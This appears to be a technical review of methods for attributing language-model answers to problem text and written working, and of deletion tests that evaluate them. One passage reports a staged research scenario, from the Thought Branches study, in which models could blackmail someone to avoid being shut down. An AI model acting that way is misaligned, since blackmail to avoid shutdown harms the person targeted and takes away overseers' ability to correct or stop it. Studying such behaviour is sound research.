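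A language model differs from this toy function more than the pencil problem suggests. The model receives the embedding of the token "3" rather than the quantity 3, and the embedding of "9" need not be three times as large in any sense. An embedding made of zeros doesn't represent the number zero. Gradient × input matches leave-one-out in the toy function because the function is a straight line in each variable when the others are fixed. This isn't true of a transformer, so there is no particular reason to expect the two methods to match.

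The signs also mean something different. In the toy function, the 5 scores −5 because it makes the result smaller. In a language model, the target is the token "7", and if the model subtracts correctly, the 5 should score positive because it makes "7" more likely and "12" less likely.

The double counting does carry over. In the invented example from earlier, blanking either the 3 or the 4 alone lowered the logit of "7" by 3.0, and blanking both lowered it by 3.4. Leave-one-out gives each number 3.0. The Shapley value averages the effect of restoring a number when the other is present (3.0) and when the other is missing (0.4), so each number gets 1.7. The Shapley values correctly divide the 3.4 drop from blanking both numbers, but only the leave-one-out scores correctly predict the drop from blanking one.

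## Tracing an answer back through the written working

Suppose a model answers the pencil problem with two lines of written working:

> Step 1: 3 × 4 = 12.
> Step 2: 12 − 5 = 7.

A heat map for the final "7" may then highlight mostly the "12" and the "5" in step 2, and barely highlight the sentence about the boxes. The map is accurate for the last subtraction, but it leaves out half of the problem, so it doesn't fully explain the answer.

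### Scores that stop at the working

*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by giving it eight solved examples followed by a new question. The examples contained either bare answers or answers with an explanation, which prompted the model to write an explanation too. Wu and colleagues marked by hand the tokens that a person would consider relevant (in GSM8K, mostly numbers and words like "increased") and computed gradient-based scores for the final answer token. Written working lowered the scores of the relevant tokens on all four question sets with all four scoring methods, although Wu and colleagues had expected it to raise them.

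Wu and colleagues suspected that the scores were diluted because they were spread over more tokens. They also found that the scores of relevant tokens varied less with written working, both when they reworded the questions and when they ran the same question 20 times. They took this as a sign that the working makes the model treat the question more consistently. That reading is doubtful because smaller scores have a smaller spread anyway, the working didn't make GPT-J any better at arithmetic, and each set had only 50 questions.

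An informal experiment from the same year computed Shapley values for the numbers in a single worked solution. It blanked the earlier numbers in every combination and recorded how probable each later number remained. Some results matched what a person would expect, such as a 3 that depended heavily on the "23 − 20" just before it. The experiment used Shapley values to account for redundancy, since a model may follow the majority among several copies of a number. The scores were more spread out for GPT-4 than for two older OpenAI models, which would fit with more redundancy in stronger models, but one solution is weak evidence. Shapley values also require too much computation to use on long solutions.

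Later work suggested another way to interpret the low scores on the question. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the written working as absorbing the score. They asked Qwen3-8B to follow a value through a chain of variable assignments. As the working grew longer, its share of the score for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90%. The proportion of the relevant input tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% when the model answered directly to under 10% when it wrote out its working. This pilot used only one example, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern is expected because each token depends most directly on the text just before it. On this view, the drop that Wu and colleagues found doesn't show that GPT-J used the question less. The model may have used it while writing the working, which scores for the answer token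 alone can't show.

### CAGE: adding up the paths

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025) introduces CAGE, which extends attribution scores back through the working. CAGE applies any method that can explain a single prediction to each sentence the model wrote, and scores how much all earlier text, including earlier working, contributed to that sentence. Previous methods kept only the scores for the problem and discarded those for the working.

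The table below shows the pencil problem with invented numbers and omits the question sentence to save space. The scoring method replaces one sentence at a time with end-of-text markers and records how much the log-probability of each step falls. The arrows show what CAGE turns each raw score into.

| Step being explained | Boxes sentence | Brother's age | Giving-away sentence | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
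| Step 1: 3 × 4 = 12 | 3.6 → 0.9 | 0 → 0 | 0.4 → 0.1 | – |
| Step 2: 12 − 5 = 7 | 0.4 → 0.1 | −0.2 → 0 | 1.6 → 0.4 | 2.0 → 0.5 |

CAGE first sets negative scores to zero, then divides each row by its total (4.0 in both rows here) so the row sums to one. A direct method would take the second row, ignore step 1, and rescale the remaining scores the same way. The boxes sentence would get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the giving-away sentence 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A reader would conclude that the answer came mostly from the 5 pencils Maya gave away.

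CAGE instead passes the 0.5 that step 2 drew from step 1 back to whatever step 1 drew on:

$$\text{boxes: } 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.55 \qquad \text{giving away: } 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

For longer working, let $A$ be a square table with a row and a column for every unit, where $A_{ij}$ is the share that unit $i$ draws from unit $j$. The rows for the problem's own sentences are all zeros. Multiplying the table by itself gives the influence that passes through exactly one intermediate unit, multiplying again gives the influence that passes through two, and so on. The total is

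$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs from earlier text to later text. In the pencil example, $A^3$ is already zero. To explain several steps at once, CAGE adds up their rows of $Y$.

The result can also be understood as a random walk. The walk starts at step 2, jumps to one of that step's sources with the probabilities in the step's row, and keeps jumping in the same way until it lands on a sentence of the problem. In this example, 55% of walks end at the boxes sentence. The traced scores for one step always sum to one because every walk ends at some sentence of the problem.

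It also means that the total can't reveal a mistake, whereas it can with integrated gradients. CAGE's scores would sum to one even if the numbers in the table were nonsense, so the evidence has to come from tests on models. In Walker and Ewetz's deletion tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the traced scores beat the direct ones every time.

### What the path sum assumes

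Multiplying shares along a path assumes that whatever step 2 took from step 1 came from the boxes sentence and the giving-away sentence in the same 9-to-1 mix as step 1 as a whole. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose step 1 had been "Her brother's age doesn't matter, and 3 × 4 = 12", and that it drew 0.4 of its score from the brother's sentence. Step 2 uses only the 12, but CAGE would still give the brother's sentence 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The distractor would get a substantial score because the model had correctly dismissed it. Splitting step 1 into two units would fix this case. Splitting everything into tokens would fix more cases, but the amount of computation rises quickly, since every generated token then needs its own set of scores.

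Walker and Ewetz defend the assumption by saying that CAGE is an abstraction for following influence and isn't meant to reproduce the model's internal computation. They add that integrated gradients, relevance propagation and attention rollout also rely on linear approximations. That precedent isn't very reassuring, because attention rollout, which also multiplies tables whose rows sum to one, did worse than random scores in the Llama 2-7b tests described earlier.

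The second assumption is that negative influence can be ignored. In the invented table, the brother's sentence had a raw score of −0.2 for step 2, so it made the correct subtraction slightly less likely, perhaps because the 9 was a plausible number to use. CAGE sets this score to zero, so someone studying distractors could no longer tell the sentence apart from an irrelevant one.

Walker and Ewetz accept that negative scores can carry information, but they object that signs flip as negative scores multiply along a path, so that effects cancel and sizes become unstable. Sign flips can be correct, because a sentence that suppresses a misleading step helps the answer. The growth in size is more serious. When the rows don't sum to one, products along many paths can become enormous, and Walker and Ewetz show an example in which one sentence that nobody asked about scores far higher than all the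 others.

They also tested both choices on 100 questions from MorehopQA, a reading task in which the model must combine several facts and then do something further with the result. One of their measures, RISE, tracks how much of the original output's probability remains as text is deleted, starting with the highest-scored, so lower is better. With sentence replacement as the scoring method on Qwen3-8B, RISE was 0.241 for direct scores and 0.186 for CAGE. It rose to 0.212 when CAGE's rows no longer summed to one, and to 0.214 when negative scores were also kept. With a method that combines attention and integrated gradients, the three versions of CAGE scored nearly the same, at 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354.

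Walker and Ewetz conclude that both constraints are essential. Their results support scaling the rows, at least for sentence replacement, but the evidence for dropping negative scores is weaker. Keeping negative scores barely changed RISE on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, though it worsened the 14B model's result on MAS, a related measure that also takes the sizes of the scores into account, from 0.205 to 0.254. They didn't test keeping negative scores while also controlling the size of each row, which would have separated the effects of the two constraints. None of the questions in these ablations were arithmetic word problems.

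### FlashTrace: scoring a whole span at once

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before answering, and computing a separate set of attribution scores for each token can take hours. FlashTrace, a method from Pan and colleagues, scores a whole span of text in one pass.

It works with the lists of numbers inside the model. At each layer, a token's new state $y$ is a sum of several parts: its previous state, what attention brings in from earlier tokens, and the output of the feed-forward block. FlashTrace scores a part $z$ by how much smaller $y$ would be without it:

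$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\left(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\right)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. If $y$ is (3, −1) and $z$ is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. If $z$ is (−2, 0), the difference is 4 − 6 = −2, so the score is set to zero. FlashTrace therefore ignores opposing contributions, as CAGE does, but at an earlier stage.

For a span $S$, the method adds up the states of all its tokens and treats the sum as a single target. This saves time because of how attention works. What token $i$ receives from token $j$ is an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times a vector $v_j$ that doesn't depend on $i$, so

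$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The vector $v_j$ has thousands of entries and is slow to compute, but it needs computing only once per source token. The remaining work is adding single numbers. For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took more than 38 minutes.

The faster method loses some detail. Adding the states together can cancel opposite contributions, although Pan and colleagues didn't see this harm their results. They found that scores become vague when many tokens each contribute a little, and that formatting tokens sometimes score too high. They also point out that proximity measures how much of a token's information reaches the span, which isn't the same as the token's causal effect.

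To get back to the problem, FlashTrace repeats the procedure. The first pass explains the answer, and some of the score lands on the working. The second pass explains the working, weighting each of its tokens by the score it has just received. If $w^{(k)}$ is the score that lands on the problem in pass $k$, counting from zero, and $\rho_k$ is the share that lands on the working, the final scores are

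$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

With the invented pencil weights and step 2 as the answer, the first pass gives 0.1 and 0.4 to the two sentences and 0.5 to step 1. The second pass splits step 1's 0.5 between the same two sentences in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, so their totals are again 0.55 and 0.45.

The two methods differ on longer working because Pan and colleagues repeat the pass only once. If 80% of the score lands on the working each time, two passes assign 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 of the score to the problem, and the remaining 64% never reaches it. The ranking of the sentences might still be right, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

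Pan and colleagues write that the repeat significantly improves faithfulness, but their own ablation on MorehopQA shows little benefit. RISE worsened slightly, from 0.127 without a repeat to 0.128 with one, 0.130 with two and 0.133 with three. MAS improved from 0.209 to 0.205 with one repeat but was back at 0.209 with three. They had more success with a much slower version that traces every token separately. Its RISE was 0.116, compared with 0.146 for the same underlying scoring method without tracing. One dataset is too little for a firm conclusion, but the figures fit with tracing being useful when tokens stay separate, and with most of FlashTrace's advantage coming from the way it scores spans.

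Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, object to the small number of repeats. Their method, VTRACE, sums over all paths with the formula $(I - \gamma \hat{W})^{-1} - I$, where $\hat{W}$ is a table of pairwise scores and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to longer paths. With $\gamma = 1$ this has the same algebraic form as CAGE's sum, but VTRACE divides every entry in the table by the largest one, whereas CAGE makes each row sum to one. In one example, a model answered a question about a photograph in which an officer's cap mattered. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct score, 51st along the strongest path and 2nd over all paths. Yuan and colleagues chose this example to make their point, and they tested VTRACE only on models that take images as well as text.

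### AttriCoT: removing one unit at a time

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, June 2026) describes AttriCoT, a method that needs only the model's output token probabilities. It deletes one unit at a time, which can be a sentence of the problem or a step of the working, and runs the model on the remaining text. Each run gives the average log-probability per token of every later step. The pencil example has three sentences and two steps, so it takes five runs plus one on the full text.

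For each step $t$, AttriCoT then fits a linear model of that log-probability:

$$S_t = \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$$

Each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The $x_s$ are sentences of the problem, the $y_\tau$ are earlier steps, and the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the attribution scores.

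By default, this method is nearly equivalent to leave-one-out. When each run removes a single unit, the linear model can fit the data exactly, and each coefficient equals the drop in log-probability caused by removing that unit. (An optional penalty shrinks the coefficients somewhat.) If step 2 has a log-probability of −0.1 per token with the full text and −2.1 without step 1, then step 1 scores 2.0. The linear model is only useful when some runs remove two units together. Wei and colleagues tried this with twice the computation, and the scores improved by less than 1% on GSM8K in their deletion test.

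A linear model also can't represent redundancy. Suppose the 12 appears twice in the working, and removing either mention lowers step 2's score by only 0.1, while removing both lowers it by 2.0. No pair of fixed coefficients fits all three numbers. The same difficulty motivated the Shapley values in 2023, and Wei and colleagues list both the linear form and the one-at-a-time removals among their limitations.

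AttriCoT produces a table of links between units and doesn't add them up along paths. Deleting the boxes sentence while "3 × 4 = 12" stays in place will hardly affect step 2, so the sentence gets a low score for step 2 and a high one for step 1. A person has to follow the links from the answer back to the problem. This is more work than reading one heat map, but it avoids assuming that influence flows in fixed proportions, and it keeps the negative scores.

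The tables also show when a model depends directly on the problem. Wei and colleagues compared the average score of the problem's sentences with that of all earlier units, for four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The ratio started high, fell, and then generally rose again to a peak between about half and four-fifths of the way through the working. They suggest that the models return to the problem to check a candidate answer, but haven't tested this yet.

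### Masking a step or letting the model write a new one

All the methods so far keep the model's response fixed. In real use, a model that hadn't written "3 × 4 = 12" would have written something else. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared what happens when the model can write something else with what happens when it can't. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard MATH problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

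Their masking method blocks all attention from later tokens to one sentence, in every layer, without changing the text. They measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence shift, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. AttriCoT has a narrower measure, which uses only the probability of the tokens that the model actually wrote.

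Their resampling method cuts the solution off just before a sentence $S_i$ and has the model continue from there 100 times. It does the same with $S_i$ left in. It keeps only the continuations whose replacement sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, and compares the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $A'$ is the answer after a different sentence and $A$ is the answer after the original one.

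In the pencil problem, masking "3 × 4 = 12" would probably make the 12 in step 2 much harder to predict, so step 1 would score high. With resampling, the model might instead write "First I'll count the pencils in each box" and still reach 12 and then 7, in which case step 1 would score close to zero. The scores differ because masking measures whether step 2 used the text of step 1, whereas resampling measures whether the answer depended on the model having written step 1.

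In the MATH solutions, masking and resampling scores had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because masking captures direct effects, resampling captures both direct and indirect effects, and sampling adds noise. Still, the correlation is too low for one method to replace the other. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that masking puts the model in a situation it didn't meet in training.

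Resampling gave the highest importance to sentences that make a plan or express doubt, and less to calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its initial approach led to 20, because it counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. In sentence 13 it planned to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. An older technique, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately, did not detect that sentence's importance because the model hadn't done the calculation yet.

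Even resampling can underestimate a step's importance if the model brings the same idea back later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until a sentence's content did not reappear in the rest of the response. They tested a staged scenario in which models could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had a negligible effect on the decision, while sentences that made plans had a larger effect. The equivalent for the pencil problem would be a solution in which the 12 never appears in any form, and a model might hardly ever write one.

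The same work also gives a reason to distrust edits written by hand. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the next stretch of text in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model itself had produced at that point. A model may ignore or correct text it would not have written. These figures come from decisions rather than calculations, but typing "3 × 4 = 14" into a model's working carries the same risk.

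Macar and colleagues argue that a single response is not enough to support claims about what caused an answer. In a further experiment, they gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and studied 40 questions on which the hint worked. The hint's influence built up gradually over many sentences, and the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often. An attribution map of a fixed response can't show this drop, because it scores only the words in that response.

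Wei and colleagues defend working with a single response because a user who sees a particular solution may want that solution explained. Working with one response also takes far less compute. Resampling 100 times from each of 144 sentences requires about 14,400 continuations, while AttriCoT requires roughly one run per unit.

Resampling only works when the answers vary, and on easy problems they may not, so Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If a model answered "7" to the pencil problem on every attempt, resampling would give every step an importance of zero. Fixed-response methods would still produce scores. Those scores could support the claim that step 2 used the 12 from step 1 and that step 1 used the 3 and the 4, but not the claim that the model needed to write step 1 to get the answer right.

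## Testing scores by deleting parts of the input

A map that ranks the boxes sentence first implies that removing this sentence would lower the probability of the model's response more than removing any other. Deletion tests check this by removing the units of the problem one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, until none remain. After each removal, the tester runs the model on the remaining text and measures the probability of its original response. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early.

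Suppose the units are the first three sentences of the pencil problem, and the question stays in place. Rescaling sets the response's probability to 1 for the full problem and 0 when all three sentences are deleted.

| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, giving away, brother's age | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Brother's age, giving away, boxes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 |

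The last column is the area under the curve when straight lines join the points and each removal counts as a third of the width. For the first order, it is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1 + 0.4}{2} + \frac{0.4 + 0.1}{2} + \frac{0.1 + 0}{2}\right) = 0.33$$

The second order starts with the distractor, which hardly matters, so its curve stays high for longer.

### RISE, MAS and AUPC

RISE is this area, so lower is better. The name comes from a 2018 method for explaining image models. Papers compute RISE differently. Walker and Ewetz remove whole sentences and track the probability of the output. Liang and colleagues remove tokens in 20 steps and track the log-probability of the entire response, including the written working. Both replace the removed text with end-of-text markers, but because of the other differences, a RISE of 0.2 in one paper doesn't mean the same as 0.2 in the other.

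RISE depends only on the order of the scores. Magnitude Aligned Scoring, or MAS, also checks their sizes. Let $s_k$ be the rescaled height of the curve after $k$ removals, and let $a_k$ be the share of the total attribution score that belongs to units still in the text. MAS is the area under

$$s_k + |s_k - a_k|$$

so any mismatch between the two makes it larger. Suppose a map gives the boxes sentence 0.6, the giving-away sentence 0.3 and the brother's age 0.1. The remaining shares are then 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which match the first curve exactly, and MAS equals RISE at 0.33. A flatter map with scores of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 has the same order and the same RISE, but its MAS is 0.45. (Liang and colleagues also cap the heights at 1 and stretch the curve to run from 0 to 1, which changes nothing here.)

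MAS has a drawback for multiplication. In the earlier invented example, blanking both the 3 and the 4 lowered the logit of "7" by 3.4, while blanking either one alone lowered it by 3.0. Removing the first number, whichever it is, therefore produces 88% of the effect and leaves only 12%. A map that scores the two numbers equally still has half of its total left at that point, so MAS penalizes it. Although the two numbers matter equally, a map would have to give one of them 88% of the score to match the curve.

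AUPC measures the loss itself, so higher is better. Wei and colleagues compute it for every step a model writes. For step $y_t$, the loss after removing the $k$ top-ranked earlier units is

$$D_t(k) = \frac{1}{|y_t|}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid \text{all earlier units}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{earlier units without the top } k)\Big]$$

where $|y_t|$ is the number of tokens in the step. The earlier units include the sentences of the problem and the steps already written. Removal stops at 20% of them, and the final figure averages the curves over all steps. The losses have no fixed upper limit, so an AUPC is only meaningful next to another one for the same model and the same problems.

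### Results on mathematics

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B. These include context length probing, which measures how a prediction changes as the model receives more of the text, and information flow routes, which trace contributions through the model's internal representations. The perturbation method is leave-one-out with masking. The table shows results for 100 MATH problems and, for contrast, 100 examples of a retrieval task in which the model follows a variable through two assignments, with parallel chains of assignments as distractors.

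| Method | RISE, MATH | MAS, MATH | RISE, variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.380 | 0.520 | 0.384 |
| ReAGent | 0.388 | 0.536 | 0.438 |
| Context length probing | 0.362 | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Information flow routes | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.161 |
| AttnLRP | 0.368 | 0.524 | 0.319 |
| FlashTrace | 0.349 | 0.446 | 0.132 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.232 | 0.332 | 0.100 |

On MATH, six of the methods are nearly tied, with RISE between 0.349 and 0.388, and DeltaTrace is far ahead. On variable tracking, the same six range from 0.132 to 0.438, a spread almost eight times as wide. This is probably because most of the text in a retrieval task is irrelevant, so a method gains a lot by finding the few lines that matter. Competition problems like those in MATH are short and dense, so a good ranking helps less.

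Better scores than those in the near-tie are possible, though. DeltaTrace's lead over FlashTrace is larger on MATH than on any of the other 12 tasks. Ranking by signed scores could explain part of this lead, since FlashTrace has no negative scores, but the lead is about as large on MAS, which sets DeltaTrace's negative scores to zero. Liang and colleagues compared only these two methods on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that combines attention with a recurrent memory, and DeltaTrace was again ahead on MATH, at 0.264 against 0.378. But FlashTrace had the better RISE, 0.352 against 0.429, when Qwen3-8B had to look up eight keys in a long text.

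It's less clear what we can conclude about the calculation from a good RISE on a whole response. Suppose the stored response is "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7". Without the boxes sentence, the model has little basis for predicting the 3 and the 4. It can still predict the 12 from the "3 × 4" before it, and the 7 from "12 − 5". Most of the lost probability would then come from the places where the response copies numbers from the problem, so a method could do well on this test mainly by finding the words that the model copied.

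Walker and Ewetz used easier problems, 500 of them from MultiArith and SVAMP, each with at least three sentences. They tested five scoring methods with and without CAGE's tracing, on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. RISE and MAS together give 40 comparisons. CAGE won all 40, with an average improvement of 16%. (The 40% in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, which compares scores with sentences known to matter.)

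That consistency is good evidence for tracing, even though the 40 results aren't independent, because they share the same problems and RISE and MAS usually move together. But the underlying scoring method can matter more than the tracing. On the larger Llama model, tracing improved the RISE of integrated gradients only from 0.429 to 0.412, while replacing one sentence at a time scored 0.285 without tracing and 0.221 with it. The distractors in this set are also very easy. Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of each problem, and a method gets credit for ranking them last. The brother's age would be a harder test, since a model could mistakenly use the 9 in the calculation.

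Wei and colleagues ran AttriCoT on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. They compared it mainly with two variants of the masking method from *Thought Anchors*. They also asked each model to list the earlier units most important for each step it wrote. The table gives the AUPC for each approach. "DS" marks models that DeepSeek trained for reasoning.

| Model | AttriCoT | Better Thought Anchors variant | Model's own ranking | Own ranking, given an example |
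|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231 | 196 | 89 | 107 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 217 | 182 | 96 | 118 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 139 | 123 | 61 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 167 | 161 | 67 | 50 |

AttriCoT comes first on every model, but its margin over the better variant of Thought Anchors ranges from 3% on Qwen3-8B to 19% on DS-Qwen-14B. The models' own rankings do much worse. Using a far larger model to do the ranking helps only a little. GPT-OSS-120B reached 136 when it ranked the units in DS-Llama-8B's solutions after seeing an example. At least by this test, asking a model which parts of its solution mattered is a poor substitute for measuring their importance.

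### Damaged prompts

A deletion test, like leave-one-out scoring, gives the model text unlike its usual input, so a fall in the response's probability could come from the missing information or from the damage to the prompt.

In the film-review check described earlier, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that the instruction-following Gemma-2b treated nearly all masked texts as abnormal, but few of the texts with fluent replacements. When words were deleted outright, it treated between 20% and 81% of the texts as abnormal, depending on which attribution method had chosen the words. This range is a problem for comparing methods, because a test that measures lost probability could give a method a higher score for producing strange text more often.

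The damage also affects which method ranks highest. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked six attribution methods under seven ways of replacing words. The rankings largely agreed for the version of Gemma-2b they had trained on the task. For the instruction-following version, the rankings agreed only among the three replacements that used a language model to write fluent text. Most research on word problems uses general instruction-following models.

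Liang and colleagues' procedure can magnify the effect of a single bad prompt. It counts any score below that of the fully masked problem as zero, and it keeps the curve from rising after a fall. If a half-masked problem makes the response less probable than the fully masked one does, the curve drops to zero and stays there, even if further masking makes the response more probable. This could easily happen in arithmetic. A prompt that still mentions giving away 5 pencils but not the boxes may suggest a wrong answer, whereas a row of markers suggests no particular answer.

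Replacing tokens with fluent text avoids most of the damage that deleting them causes. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh designed a test in which an editor model replaces the top-ranked 10% of tokens to favor a rival label. If the prediction doesn't change, the editor replaces another 10%, up to half of the text. A more faithful attribution map should need fewer replacements to change the prediction. On short film reviews with one of the editors, the best method needed 33% of the tokens replaced on average for the task-trained model, compared with 45% for random choices. For the instruction-following model, the best method's advantage was much smaller, at 41% compared with 45%.

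Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification tasks, but the same idea works for the pencil problem. Changing "gives away" to "finds" produces an ordinary problem whose answer is 17. This kind of edit tests whether the model used the meaning of the phrase, which is usually what people want to know. However, the editor can bias the test. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that it may flip the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the model. If a model subtracts whenever "left" appears, an editor could change the answer by adding or removing that word anywhere in the text.

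### Different ways of removing text

ICE, the framework of Basu and Chakraborty, deliberately varies how the text disappears. It reverses the usual test by keeping the top 20% of tokens and removing the others. The share of the prediction that survives is

$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. In their example, a film review scores 0.78 in full, 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 when empty, so 79% of the prediction survives. The test then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. If the map's tokens do better than 46 of these sets, its win rate is 92%.

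The gap between deleting the other tokens and replacing them reached 44 percentage points in the Llama 3.2 case described earlier, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. But across 21 combinations of model and short-text task, the median gap was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6. Deletion gave the higher win rate in two-thirds of those combinations. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher rate, possibly because deleting most of a long text does more damage.

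A small side experiment is more worrying for the results on mathematics. For GPT-2 on 100 film reviews, attention maps had a win rate of 60% when the other tokens were deleted and 13% when they were replaced with mask or padding tokens. Basu and Chakraborty left such masking out of their main tests because it makes models of this type produce degenerate outputs. The deletion tests on MATH and on the MultiArith and SVAMP problems both use end-of-text markers, which resemble masking more than true deletion. The markers may disrupt newer models less than masks disrupted GPT-2. Repeating the mathematics tests with true deletion or fluent replacement would show whether the markers affected the results.

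ICE can't resolve this question because none of its main tasks involves mathematics. GSM8K appears only in a preliminary extension, which tests written reasoning instead of attribution scores. Corrupting the reasoning often changed the answer, but the reasoning alone was often not enough to recover it. The 44 points therefore don't measure the uncertainty of a heat map for an arithmetic problem.

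### Random rankings and equal amounts of text

A RISE of 0.33 is hard to judge on its own. In the invented pencil example, suppose that removing only the sentence about giving pencils away leaves a probability of 0.55, and that keeping only that sentence leaves 0.15. The six possible orders of removal then have areas from 0.33 to 0.63, with an average of 0.46, so a ranking that scores 0.46 is no better than chance. With so few units, a tester can run every order and report where a method's ranking falls among them. For longer problems, a random sample of orders is enough.

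None of the three comparisons on mathematics includes random rankings. This matters most for the six methods with similar scores on MATH, some of which may be no better than chance. It also matters for the models' own rankings on GSM8K. An AUPC of 89 is poor compared with 231, but without the AUPC of a random ranking, we can't tell whether the model ranked its own steps any better than chance.

Attribution maps sometimes do worse than chance. Basu and Chakraborty found win rates below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, English task and method under deletion, and 14 of the 18 involved gradients. In the most striking cases, gradient maps for a Llama 3.1 model gave the top score to "a" in reviews full of words like "gorgeous" and "witty", and did worse than every random set. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 combinations "anti-faithful", which overstates the problem. Only two had win rates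 below 40%, and many of the maps in the other 16 are better described as uninformative than misleading.

Random rankings of the same size also control for differences in the amount of text. A test that keeps the selected words tends to favor longer selections because more of the problem survives. A test that removes whole sentences can favor a method that happens to rank long sentences first, because it destroys more of the problem at each step. For example, the boxes sentence has eight words and the giving-away sentence has five. Comparing selections with equal numbers of words removes that advantage.

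Even when a test compares methods on equal amounts of text, the result can depend on the amount. In one check on German text with GPT-2, gradient maps had a win rate of 54.5% and attention maps 47.2% when the test kept 10% of the tokens. When it kept 50%, gradient maps fell to 42.0% and attention maps rose to 66.6%. RISE needs no cutoff because it covers the whole ranking. AUPC depends only on the top 20%, so mistakes further down don't affect it, such as a distractor ranked above a number the model used.

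### Methods that match the test

A search can look directly for the word ranking with the best deletion score, without using an attribution method. Zhou and Shah did this for two metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the prediction as the top-ranked words are removed, so it is close to one minus RISE when the prediction falls from 1 to 0. Sufficiency is the average shortfall from the original prediction as the words are restored, starting with the most important.

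Zhou and Shah's sentences averaged 19 words, which can be ranked in about $10^{17}$ ways, too many to try. But both metrics are averages over steps, so a partial ranking has a partial score. Their search starts by trying each word in first place, then repeatedly keeps the 100 best partial rankings and extends them by one word. On a small sentiment model, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME (the best of the ordinary methods), 0.509 for deleting single words, and 0.218 for random rankings.

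Zhou and Shah found little sign that a ranking built for the metric is bad in other ways. Their rankings did well on several other metrics and were competitive in tests where the important words were known. They conclude that people should use the search, and they have a point, because anyone who treats a metric as the definition of a good explanation has no reason to prefer a method that scores worse on it.

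The argument is less convincing for arithmetic, because the order of deletions that ruins a response fastest may not reflect how much each number contributed. Once the 3 is gone from the pencil problem, removing the 4 does little further harm. So the best ranking for a deletion test may be the 3, then the 5, then the 4, even though the 3 and the 4 have the same role in the multiplication. A good deletion score is evidence that a ranking predicts the effects of removing text in that order, but it doesn't fully define faithfulness.

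Zhou and Shah also prove that scores from deleting single words are optimal on two other metrics. One measures whether removing the highest-scoring word changes the decision. The other measures how well the scores correlate with the effects of removing each word separately. The proof is almost immediate because the scores are those effects, so a good result on these metrics shows only that the method is consistent with itself.

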